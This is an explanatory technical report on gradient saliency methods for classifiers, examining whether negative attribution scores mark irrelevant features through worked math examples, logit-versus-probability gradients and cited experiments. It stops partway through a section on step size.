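# Negative scores in gradient saliency: what they mean and whether they mark irrelevant features

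## Gradient saliency and the three readings of a negative score

Gradient saliency is a family of methods for explaining a single output of a machine learning model. Each method gives every component of the input an attribution score, which depends on how the output responds when that component changes. Researchers developed the methods mainly on image classifiers, where the components are pixels and the scores form a heatmap in the shape of the image, called a saliency map. The same calculation works on medical measurements, words or the letters of a DNA sequence.

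Many of the scores are negative, and people who work with saliency maps have never agreed on how to handle them. They often treat a pixel with a negative score as irrelevant, or suspect that the model relies on something no sensible person would count as evidence. Whether either reaction is right depends on how the scores are calculated.

### From classifier to saliency map

A trained classifier is a function whose internal constants were set during training, using examples with known answers, and stay fixed when a saliency map is computed. Its input is a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$, called features. For a grey-scale photograph, the features are the brightness values of the pixels; for a colour photograph, they are the amounts of red, green and blue in each pixel. The function returns a score $S_c(x)$, called a logit, for each class $c$, such as "cat" or "dog", and the predicted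 class is the one with the highest score. A softmax usually then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

One can therefore ask how steeply the function rises or falls at a given input. If the "cat" logit behaves like $3x_1 - 2x_2 + 5$ near some photograph, then raising $x_1$ by 0.1 increases the logit by 0.3, while raising $x_2$ by 0.1 decreases it by 0.2. The slopes 3 and −2 are the logit's partial derivatives, and the gradient is the full list of these, one per feature. In a real network the function curves, so the slopes differ from image to image, and a gradient describes only one class at one image.

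Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) made some of the first such maps in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They ran an image forward through a network to get the logits, then ran backpropagation, the chain-rule procedure used in training to adjust the network's parameters, back to the pixels. A single backward pass gives the derivative for every pixel. They took the absolute value of each derivative and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three values at each pixel.

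They wanted to find objects, and expected the object to lie where pixels "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most". A segmentation procedure that started from the maps reached an error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, a respectable result for a network trained only on image labels. The winner, which had stronger supervision, reached 29.9%. Whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the class score hardly matters for finding an object, which may be why the minus signs seemed expendable.

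### Raw gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients

Three scores come up again and again, and "negative" means something slightly different in each.

The raw gradient is the partial derivative itself:

$$\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient saliency measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a given input. According to the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, increasing a pixel's colour value raises the prediction for the class if the gradient is positive and lowers it if the gradient is negative.

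Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the feature's own value:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient times input estimates how much a feature contributes to the output. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, described it as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. When the product is negative, linear extrapolation predicts that zeroing the feature would raise the logit.

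A linear model in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between sensitivity and contribution. It gives an investor's capital in ten years as $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums in two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor has put 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the products of gradient and input are 1,050 and 100, and most of the final capital comes from the first. Both rankings are valid, and Ancona and colleagues call the raw gradient a local attribution and the product a global one.

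Extrapolating in a straight line fails when the function bends. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the raw gradient and gradient times input are both zero, although the whole output of 1 is due to $x$.

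Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a straight line from a reference point $x'$ to the input:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a reference point of 0, the slope is 1 for half the line and 0 for the other half. Multiplying the average slope, 0.5, by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. The method is designed so that its scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the reference point, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral.

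The reference point, which many papers call the baseline, stands for "no information". Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image for photographs and an all-zero vector for text, and advised developers to check that the model's output there is close to zero. A feature has a negative integrated gradient when its share of the change in output between the reference point and the actual input lowers the class score.

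### Three ways to read the minus sign

*Guided AbsoluteGrad* (Huang and Liu, 2024) sorts earlier work on negative gradients into three groups that still apply. Some researchers drop negative values, some decide how to treat them based on the dataset, and some keep only the gradient's magnitude.

More methods drop negative values than handle them in any other way. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced one such method, Guided Backpropagation. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the derivative at any ReLU whose forward input was negative. Guided Backpropagation also blocks it wherever the derivative arriving from the layer above is negative, on the grounds that such values belong to neurons that decrease the activation being studied. This produced much sharper images.

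Guided Backpropagation maps no longer show the gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged. Two small examples, both at $x = 1$, show how the results can differ. If the output is $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the true derivative is −1, but Guided Backpropagation returns 0, so the only feature the output depends on disappears from the map. If the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which is always zero, the true derivative is 0, but Guided Backpropagation blocks the negative branch and returns 1.

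*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) drops negative values later in the process. It stops the backward pass at the network's last convolutional layer, where units still correspond to rough positions in the image. It then averages the gradient over each of that layer's feature maps, sums the maps using those averages as weights, and sets every negative total to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues reasoned that negative pixels "are likely to belong to other categories in the image", and found that the method located objects less well without this step.

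Later in the same paper, they flipped the sign of the gradient to display the negative regions they had previously discarded. They called the result a counterfactual explanation, which shows the regions whose removal would make the model more confident in the class. So the discarded regions were still informative for a different purpose.

*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) is more exact about what the sign should mean. The method sums integrated gradients over regions of an image. The paper's example is a photograph of a cat and a dog, with scores for "cat". Adding the cat to an empty image raises the output from near 0 to 1.0, and adding the dog then lowers it to 0.6, so the dog's region has a total of −0.4. Background that doesn't affect the prediction gets roughly zero, so a negative total marks a competing region rather than an unrelated one. This differs from treating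 negative values as noise, although a reader who wants a map of only the cat may remove the dog's region under either interpretation.

*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) still clamps negative scores to zero, after centring its contribution scores by subtracting a mean. On two standard image networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, clamping improved measures of localisation and sparseness. The gain in sparseness is largely expected, since clamping leaves fewer nonzero scores. Centring without clamping sometimes did better on the pointing game, which tests whether the map's highest point falls on the object.

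Researchers who read a negative value as evidence for another class need not delete it. *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (2025) studies models that label each point of a scan as "vessel" or "background". It keeps signed gradients and interprets a negative one as a push towards "background". Because there are only two labels, it is clear which other class the negative value supports.

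In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) thought that whether to keep the gradient's sign should depend on the data. The handwritten digits in MNIST are always white, so a positive gradient is a positive signal for the class. In ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, they got clearer saliency maps from absolute values. Their tentative explanation was that the gradient for the class "ball" would be negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark background. If that is right, the minus sign in many photographs reflects lighting and contrast, and is little evidence of whether the pixel supports the class.

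The remaining view is that only a score's magnitude matters, not its sign. Simonyan and colleagues argued for it from the linear case, in which the output is a weighted sum of pixels and the magnitude of each weight defines its pixel's importance. In Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, the saliency function returns absolute values by default, so a user can work with saliency maps for a long time without seeing a negative score. Huang and Liu also built a method on magnitudes and reported supporting experiments on image models. Some of the researchers they cite go further and hypothesise that negative gradients cluster around the important features.

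Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps that use absolute values out of their comparison because absolute values hide whether a feature is evidence for or against a class. This objection is fair if the question is whether a feature raises or lowers the class score, but weaker if the question is only which features the model is sensitive to.

*Saliency Maps* points out that there is no ground truth for a correct explanation, so the matter is hard to settle by looking at the maps. Most of the evidence above measures how well a map picks out an object or how clean it looks. Selvaraju and colleagues did compare their maps with the effect of masking patches of the image. The average rank correlation over 2,510 images was 0.254, higher than the 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation but still low. The comparison also provides little evidence about the negative regions, because Grad-CAM had already set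 them to zero.

### Used, informative, plausible

Words like "irrelevant" and "implausible" conflate three questions with separate answers. A model uses a feature if changing that feature alone alters the output. A feature is informative if it is statistically associated with the correct answer. It is plausible if a person would accept it as evidence for the answer.

A classifier that tells horses from dogs might be trained on horse pictures that mostly come from one photo agency and carry its watermark in a corner. The model could learn to use the watermark, so that it raises the "horse" logit and lowers the "dog" logit. The watermark would be informative in those pictures, but nobody would accept it as a reason to call an animal a horse. In pictures from elsewhere, where horses and dogs carry the watermark equally often, the model would still use it even though it was no longer informative.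 The horse's mane might be informative and a plausible reason to call the animal a horse, even if the model did not use it.

| Feature | Used by the model | Informative | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark, in the agency's pictures | yes | yes | no |
| Watermark, where horses and dogs carry it equally often | yes | no | no |
| Mane, in a model that gets by without it | no | yes | yes |

We can see what the sign adds by computing integrated gradients for one picture, using the same picture without its watermark as the reference point. Only the watermark's pixels differ between the two pictures, so by completeness the scores of those pixels must add up to the change in the logit. The total is positive in the map for "horse" and negative in the map for "dog", although the table is the same for both maps.

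Selvaraju and colleagues found a real case of this. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each word from an image search engine. It did well on further images from the search engine but reached only 82% on their test set, and Grad-CAM maps showed that it had learned to go by faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, so hairstyle was informative in the training data, but it is not acceptable evidence of anyone's profession. After they added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, keeping its size the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%. Grad-CAM had scored the regions that exposed the problem as positive, since it shows no others.

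Two results from Sundararajan and colleagues are further evidence that the sign of a score doesn't show whether a feature is plausible evidence. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, the scores were concentrated on lesions, which a specialist would also look for. Scores were positive at the rims of the lesions and negative in the interiors, which Sundararajan and colleagues took to mean that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. The negative scores therefore fell on a plausible place to find evidence of disease. In a second network, which sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, the attributions exposed the name "charles", a highly implausible piece of evidence, as a trigger for the yes/no type rather than as evidence against it.

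Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) warn in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* that judgements of plausibility are also open to confirmation bias, in which an explanation seems right because it matches what the viewer expected. A task can have several valid solutions, and some may look odd to a human.

The only question the definitions alone help answer is whether the model uses a feature. If a function does not depend on a feature, its derivative with respect to that feature is zero everywhere, and so are all three scores. A negative score from any of them therefore means that the output responds to the feature, either at the input or somewhere on the line from the reference point. The response may be negligible, since a slope of −0.0001 is still negative. A negative score from Guided Backpropagation does not guarantee any response, as the case of the two cancelling ReLUs shows.

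A zero score does not reliably mark an irrelevant feature. The flat function of Sundararajan and colleagues has a zero gradient at an input that determines the entire output. Irrelevant inputs can also receive nonzero scores. Schwenke and Atzmueller used datasets built from logical rules, so they knew which inputs had no bearing on the class, and many methods scored those inputs above zero. They also note that neural networks cannot fully ignore an input, so some of these scores may reflect a real response to something uninformative. Some models even benefit from using such a feature, as when a suppressor variable cancels noise in another feature.

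This report examines the claim that a negative score marks a feature as irrelevant, or the model's evidence as implausible. The claim could mean that the model does not use the feature, that the feature has no association with the correct answer, or that no reasonable person would accept the feature as evidence. Taken literally, the first reading is false for the raw gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, though negative scores may still tend to fall on features that matter little. The other two readings concern the data and human judgement, but the formulas for the scores include neither the correct answer nor anyone's opinion of the evidence.

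## What a negative sign says about slope and class

Close to any one input, a straight-line formula describes even a complicated model well. That formula is the first-order Taylor expansion. If each feature $x_i$ changes by a small amount $\delta_i$, then

$$S_c(x + \delta) \approx S_c(x) + \sum_i \delta_i \, \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

A negative raw gradient means that a small increase in the feature lowers the output and a small decrease raises it, if the other features stay fixed. The more sharply the function bends near the input, the smaller the change must be for this to hold. The sign gives only the direction of the effect, so a feature with a negative gradient can still have a large effect on the output.

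### Steep slopes and absent features

The expansion is exact for the function $f = 2a - 3b$. At $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the output is 0.5. The raw gradients are 2 for $a$ and −3 for $b$, and gradient times input gives 2 and −1.5. The output is more sensitive to $b$ than to $a$, but deleting negative scores before drawing a map would remove $b$.

If $b$ is instead 0, the output rises to 2 and gradient times input for $b$ becomes 0, but the raw gradient is still −3. An absent feature can have a negative gradient because adding it would lower the output. For example, in a classifier of handwritten digits, the empty centre of a 0 could well have negative gradients for the class "0", since ink there would make the digit look more like an 8. If empty pixels have the value zero, gradient times input gives that centre a score of exactly zero, even if the prediction depends heavily on its being empty.

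Feature values can also be negative. Many developers subtract each measurement's average before training, so that a below-average blood pressure reaches the model as a negative number. The product of value and gradient then has four possible sign patterns:

| Feature's value | Raw gradient | Gradient times input | A small increase | Setting the feature to zero, by linear extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
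| positive | positive | positive | raises the output | lowers the output |
| positive | negative | negative | lowers the output | raises the output |
| negative | positive | negative | raises the output | raises the output |
| negative | negative | positive | lowers the output | lowers the output |

In the two rows with negative input values, the raw gradient and gradient times input have opposite signs. Neither is wrong, because they describe different changes. The raw gradient describes the effect of a small increase from the current value, while the product compares the current value with zero, and a negative value is a decrease from zero.

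Some scores are computed by removing a feature, and their sign depends on the order of subtraction. Ancona and colleagues used Occlusion-1, which is the original output minus the output after one feature is set to zero. For $b = 0.5$ it is $0.5 - 2 = -1.5$, the same as gradient times input. If the removal effect is instead recorded as the output after removal minus the output before, it is $+1.5$ for the same feature in the same model. A positive removal effect therefore corresponds to a negative attribution score, so the formula should be checked before comparing the two.

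### Other features can set the sign

In $2a - 3b$ the slope on $b$ is −3 whatever the value of $a$. This stops being true as soon as features interact. Atkey and Perera (2025), in *Data Provenance as Automatic Differentiation*, give a small example in which a program scores a three-by-three grid of numbers, much as an image filter scores a patch of a photograph:

$$\text{score} = x_5 - x_2 x_5 + x_4 x_6 - x_1 - x_3 - x_7 - x_9$$

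The cells are numbered from left to right and top to bottom, so $x_5$ is the centre and $x_2$ is the cell above it. With the rows (1, 2, 1), (3, 5, 4) and (1, 7, 1), the score is 3. The centre appears in the first two terms, $x_5 - x_2 x_5$, so its slope is $1 - x_2$, which is −1 here. With the centre unchanged, the slope would be +1 if the cell above it held 0, and zero if that cell held 1. Someone who saw only the gradient map would conclude that the centre counts against the score, although the formula gives it a positive weight of its own.

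Atkey and Perera propose a way to find such cases. They run the derivative calculation with signs in place of numbers, so that plus times minus is minus, and plus added to minus is a question mark. On this grid, the four corners and the top-middle cell are negative, the cells to the left and right of the centre are positive, the unused bottom-middle cell is zero, and the centre is a question mark. A question mark means that the sign depends on the magnitudes, while a definite sign holds for any magnitudes as long as every cell keeps its own sign. A deep image classifier would probably return question marks almost everywhere, because each pixel affects the output along many paths with weights of both signs.

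A slope is the sum of the contributions along all those paths, which can cancel. In another of Atkey and Perera's examples, a program adds up a purchase of 3 units and a refund of 3 units at the same price. The slope of the total with respect to the price is $3 - 3 = 0$. If the refund had been for 4 units, the slope would have been −1, although the program would use the price in the same way.

Many image classifiers do not explicitly multiply pixels together, but their ReLUs have a similar effect because other features help determine which ReLUs let a signal through. In $a - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, the slope on $a$ is +1 when $a + b$ is below 1 and −1 when it is above. At $a = 0.5$, changing $b$ from 0.2 to 0.8 therefore flips the sign of the slope on $a$. Smilkov and colleagues used dark and white balls to explain noisy signs in photographs, and their example fits this pattern because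 the sign depends on the background as well as the ball.

### Logit or probability

So far the output has been a single number, such as one class's logit. What most users read is a probability, which depends on all of the logits at once. The softmax gives class $c$ the probability

$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log p_c = S_c - \log \sum_k e^{S_k}$$

The derivative of the first term is the class's own logit gradient. For the second term, the chain rule divides the derivative of the sum by the sum itself. This leaves each class's logit gradient multiplied by $e^{S_k} / \sum_j e^{S_j}$, which is just $p_k$. Therefore

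$$\frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient of the log-probability of class $c$ is the gradient of its logit minus the average logit gradient over all classes, including $c$, weighted by their probabilities. It is negative whenever the gradient of the class's own logit is below this average. The gradient of the probability $p_c$ is the same difference multiplied by $p_c$, which is positive, so it has the same sign.

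Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the gradients of their logits with respect to a feature are 1, 3 and 0. The probability-weighted average of these gradients is $0.7 + 0.6 + 0 = 1.3$. The log-probability gradient for the first class is its logit gradient minus this average, or $1 - 1.3 = -0.3$. Raising the feature by 0.1 increases the first logit by 0.1, but the probability of the first class drops from 0.700 to about 0.676 because the second logit rises by 0.3. The feature is therefore evidence for the first class when measured by the logit gradient, but evidence against it when measured by the log-probability gradient.

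Negative signs are unavoidable in saliency maps of class probabilities. The probabilities always add up to one, so for any feature, their gradients add up to zero across classes. Any feature that affects the probabilities therefore has a negative gradient for at least one class. If negative signs marked irrelevant features, every such feature would be irrelevant to a class whose probability it changes.

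Conversely, a feature may have a logit gradient of −2 for every class. Its score is then strongly negative in every logit map, yet a small increase in the feature changes none of the probabilities. A negative raw gradient guarantees that the chosen output responds to the feature, but if that output is a logit, the prediction may not change. This is the only case so far in which a negatively scored feature could fairly be called "irrelevant", and the word would apply equally to a feature with the same positive logit gradient for every class.

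Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, generalized this. Adding any function $g(x)$ of the input to every logit multiplies both the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels, so the probabilities and the training loss stay the same. But every logit gradient changes by the gradient of $g$. In the three-class example, adding $-2x_i$ to each logit turns the gradients 1, 3 and 0 into −1, 1 and −2. The first class's logit gradient becomes negative, but its log-probability gradient is still −0.3 and the classifier's predictions are unchanged.

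Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients "are meaningless on their own". This is correct in the sense that the probabilities do not determine them, because adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Nobody normally adds such a function on purpose, but the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not constrain the part that the logits have in common.

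Even so, logit gradients of ordinary networks often pick out sensible parts of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a logit also works as an unnormalised log-density, a measure of how typical an image is of its class. Under this interpretation, a negative logit gradient means that raising the pixel's value would make the image less typical of the class, which isn't the same as making another class more likely. To test the idea, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Some versions had an extra training term that brought the implied density closer to that of real images, and another had a term that pushed it away. They then replaced the pixels that each gradient map ranked as least relevant and measured the loss of accuracy. Maps from the versions with the closer densities were the best at finding dispensable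 pixels. Even when tested on the standard network, they did better than that network's own gradients.

The experiment supports the density interpretation, although it tested how the maps rank pixels by relevance, not whether their signs are right. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid tools based on logit gradients and to judge removal tests by changes in probability or accuracy rather than logits.

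Gradients of the log-probability have weaknesses too. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss can change its gradient by any amount while barely changing its value. They also note that the gradient is close to zero when a prediction is very confident, so noise left over from training can dominate it.

### Asking why one class and not another

A little rearrangement shows where that shrinkage comes from. Separating the class's own term from the weighted average gives

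$$\frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial x_i} = (1 - p_c)\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{s \neq c} \alpha_s \frac{\partial S_s}{\partial x_i}\right), \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1 - p_c}$$

The weights $\alpha_s$ are the probabilities of the rival classes, rescaled to add up to one. In the example they are 2/3 and 1/3, so the rivals' weighted average gradient is 2 and the bracket is $1 - 2 = -1$. Multiplying by the factor in front, 0.3, gives −0.3 again. At a probability of 0.999, that factor would be 0.001. The factor shrinks every score in the map by the same proportion and never changes a sign.

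The bracket is what Wang and Wang call weighted contrast in *Why Not Other Classes?*. They argue that people who ask why a model chose a class usually want to know why it chose that class over another, which a single logit can't explain. They also show that for several methods, including the raw gradient and gradient times input, the contrast is equivalent to explaining the softmax probability, so computing it takes one backward pass from the probability instead of the logit. They note that PyTorch classifiers usually leave out the softmax, so popular tools such as Captum often explain logits even when the user has probabilities in mind.

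Wang and Wang tested the signs on nine standard networks, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They raised each pixel slightly where its score was positive and lowered it slightly where its score was negative, ignoring the sizes of the scores. When the signs came from the logit gradient, the change in the logit did not match the changes in probability and accuracy. Signs from the weighted contrast produced the largest gains in both probability and accuracy. As the Taylor expansion predicts, following the signs of an output's gradient improves that output, and a higher logit does not guarantee a higher probability.

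Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment with their own code and reached the same conclusion. They also found an error in the published equation for the nudges and learned from Wang and Wang that the largest permitted change was 0.003, not the stated 0.001.

A second experiment used Grad-CAM without its final ReLU, so that the maps kept their negative regions. In Wang and Wang's example, the classifier gave a photograph of a black-footed albatross a probability of 0.221 for the correct species and 0.731 for northern fulmar. They blurred everything that the logit-based map for "albatross" had scored as negative. The albatross probability fell to 0.013, though it should have risen if those regions were evidence against an albatross. Blurring the negative regions of the contrastive map instead raised it to 0.835.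 Most of the bird raised both logits, but raised the fulmar's more, so a map built from the albatross logit alone could not distinguish the two species.

They then ran the test on five collections of closely related classes, using images whose second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. They blurred everything except the regions with negative scores for that second class, which should lower the class's share of the top two classes' combined probability, and then measured that share.

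| Images | Share before | Keeping regions negative for the logit | Keeping regions negative for the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.290 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
| Aircraft | 0.307 | 0.352 | 0.145 |
| Food | 0.286 | 0.317 | 0.085 |
| Flowers | 0.285 | 0.369 | 0.110 |
| Cars | 0.279 | 0.405 | 0.102 |

With logit-based maps, the share rose every time. This doesn't establish that the negative regions supported the class, because blurring the parts that distinguish two birds makes the model less sure which it is looking at, and this alone would pull a share of 0.29 towards one half. On the birds, the leading class also moved from 0.710 towards one half, ending at 0.440. But under the same procedure, the contrastive maps lowered the share well below its starting point, so their minus signs do identify regions that count against the class relative to its rival. Eriksson and colleagues found the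 same pattern on the birds when they made both methods alter the same number of pixels. The share went from 0.288 to 0.402 for the logit and to 0.199 for the contrast.

The measure does favour the contrastive maps, because they are designed around relative probability. Wang and Wang themselves report that logit-based maps locate the object better. Someone who wants to know where the bird is might reasonably prefer a logit-based map, and would then have little reason to read much into its minus signs.

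The amount of negative area in a map isn't a reliable guide either. Wang and Wang wrote that ordinary, non-contrastive maps have much larger positive than negative areas. Eriksson and colleagues found the opposite for Grad-CAM in every image they selected, and suspected the difference came from how the two teams drew their maps. When they altered another method, FullGrad, to keep its signs, its maps were negative everywhere, including for the class the model had chosen.

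### What negated gradients add

The counterfactual maps of Selvaraju and colleagues, which reverse the sign of Grad-CAM's gradient, use the same single logit and show the regions that lower it. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the negated map for "cat" may well highlight the dog. But the calculation uses no other class's logit, so the map can't be used to determine whether a region supports "dog", supports something else or merely lowers the "cat" logit. Adding the same function of the input to every logit can also change this map without changing any prediction.

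*Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (2022) interprets these maps more generously, as showing what the network would have used to decide if the object it actually relied on had been absent. That claim is about a different image, one without the object, so a gradient taken at the original image can only suggest it. The paper also describes Contrast-CAM, a separate extension of Grad-CAM for questions about one class as opposed to another, which negating a single logit does not answer.

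*Explainable Image Recognition via Enhanced Slot-attention Based Classifier* (2024) further objects that negating the gradient may fail to emphasise the regions that support a negative explanation. It attributes this to the linear classifier at the end of such networks, and proposes a model that produces negative explanations during the forward pass. In the three-class example, for instance, negating the logit gradient of +1 gives −1, which Grad-CAM's final ReLU would remove, even though raising the feature makes the first class less likely.

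### What goes missing with the minus signs

If the sign carries information about the class, maps made without negative gradients should look similar for different classes. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) tested this on VGG-16 in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, using photographs that contained several kinds of object. For each image, they made one map for the class with the highest output and one for the class with the lowest, then computed the correlation between the two maps' edge patterns. A value near 1 means that the map looks much the same for both classes.

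Each comparison pairs two methods that differ mainly in how they treat negative values. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the units of each layer in turn. RectGrad passes a gradient back only where its product with the unit's activation exceeds a threshold.

| Method | Negative values take part | Negative values dropped or made positive |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, and Guided Backpropagation | 0.44 | 0.99 |
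| LRP | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| RectGrad | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.03 | 0.69 |

The Grad-CAM result shows that it matters when negative values are removed. The standard method discards negative totals only after positive and negative contributions have cancelled, and its maps for different classes hardly resemble each other. Khakzar and colleagues' variant took absolute values before summing, which raised the correlation between those maps to 0.69, and to at least 0.94 in earlier layers of the network.

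A pointing test, which checks whether the highest point of a class's map falls on an object of that class, gave the same result. Khakzar and colleagues first used each class's own map, then used the top class's map for every object in the image. With standard Grad-CAM, accuracy dropped from 74.1% to 48.9%, as it should if the maps depend on the class. With the variant, it dropped only from 60.4% to 58.1%. Plain gradients are not fully class-sensitive either. Their maps for the highest and lowest classes still correlated at 0.44, and Khakzar and colleagues remark that for many images the maps look much the same for every class.

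Replacing the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, erases what the network learned. Doing this changed the maps from Guided Backpropagation, RectGrad and positive-only LRP very little, but it did change the maps from the versions that let negative values through.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, start their explanation with a network that has one hidden layer and random weights. A ReLU unit is active only if its weight vector points to the same side as the input. The ordinary gradient adds up the weight vectors of the active units, each multiplied by a positive or negative number, and these terms largely cancel. If a rule removes the negative multipliers, the remaining vectors all point roughly the same way as the input, and with enough hidden units their sum is approximately proportional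 to it. The saliency map then reproduces the input, whatever the weights are. Zheng and colleagues extend the argument to deeper networks by also assuming that the weight vectors have equal length and are at right angles to one another, which is nearly true of random vectors in high dimensions.

This accounts for the sharpness that made Guided Backpropagation popular, but such maps can still contain information about the model. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomisation test on images that combined two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that mattered, its maps were visibly different from those of a random network, and it passed the test, as did the plain gradient. The failures therefore depend partly on the task. In an image with a single prominent object, a copy of the picture and a correct explanation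 can look very similar.

### Signs in the randomisation test

A 2018 dispute shows how much can depend on dropping signs. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* that networks with random weights gave explanations much like those of trained networks, both visually and by rank correlation. This would be damaging for an explanation method. A follow-up paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), explains why using the linear function $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. Its gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so the explanation should change when the weights change.

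In a note about the first of these papers, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced its finding for integrated gradients to two choices in the analysis: taking absolute values before comparing maps, and including pixels that could only score zero. The images were handwritten digits, in which nearly 80% of pixels are black, and the reference point was a black image. A pixel that has the same value in the input and the reference point gets an integrated gradient of zero in any network, so the maps were bound to agree on most pixels.

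With absolute values, the correlation between the trained and randomised networks' maps was nearly 1. Excluding the black pixels lowered it to about 0.4. It went no lower because every score is multiplied by the difference between the input and the reference point, which is the same in both networks. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0.0, even with the black pixels included. In their pictures, parts of the digit 8 change from positive to negative as the weights become random.

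For these digits, much of what the maps showed about the trained network was in the signs of the scores. Their sizes came partly from the image, and the same bright strokes stood out in every network. Sundararajan and Taly cautioned that they had not shown attribution methods to be trustworthy, because a map that changes with the weights depends on the model but may still describe it badly. They also studied only integrated gradients on one simple dataset, though they thought the problem was probably wider.

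*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) repeats the point that integrated gradients pass the randomisation test when the comparison keeps their signs, and argues that a method can fail the test even if its output depends on the model's parameters. Failing the test on unsigned maps is therefore weak evidence against the signed version of the same method.

### Checking the sign against three outputs

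The sign depends on both the feature and the output, so checking it means computing it for more than one output. The gradient can be taken of the class's logit, its log-probability, and the difference between its logit and that of another chosen class, usually the runner-up. This takes three backward passes instead of one. For the feature with logit gradients 1, 3 and 0, the results for the first class are +1 for the logit, −0.3 for the log-probability, −2 for the difference from the second class and +1 for the difference from the third. A small increase in the feature favours the first class over the third but the second over the first, and a single sign can't represent both effects.

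| Logit | Log-probability | What a small increase in the feature does |
|---|---|---|
| negative | negative | lowers the class's logit and makes the class less likely |
| negative | positive | lowers the class's logit, but lowers its rivals' by more on average, so the class becomes more likely |
| negative | zero | lowers the class's logit and leaves its probability unchanged |
| positive | negative | raises the class's logit, but raises its rivals' by more on average, so the class becomes less likely |

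The class difference shows which rival class is responsible. It also works better when the model is almost certain, because it lacks the factor $1 - p_c$ that makes log-probability gradients tiny. Like the log-probability, it doesn't change if the same function is added to every logit. With only two classes, the log-probability and the class difference always agree in sign, so one is enough.

For gradient times input, the same comparison works after multiplying each gradient by the feature's value. With integrated gradients, the map for a class difference is exactly one logit map minus the other if both use the same reference point. The log-probability map requires a separate run because the weights on the rival classes change with the class probabilities along the line from the reference point to the input.

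## How step size and averaging change the sign

A gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change in a feature, but most questions about a feature concern a larger change, such as a pixel going black or a blood test coming back ten points higher. The gradient and the effect of the larger change can have opposite signs, even in a model with only one feature.

Take $f(x) = x(1 - x)$ at $x = 0.2$. The output is 0.16 and the slope is $1 - 2x = 0.6$, so a small increase raises the output. The average slope between 0.2 and some other point $t$ is the change in output divided by the distance:

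$$\frac{f(t) - f(0.2)}{t - 0.2} = \frac{-(t - 0.2)(t - 0.8)}{t - 0.2} = 0.8 - t$$

| Feature moves from 0.2 to | Output | Change in output | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.21 | +0.05 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.09 | +0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
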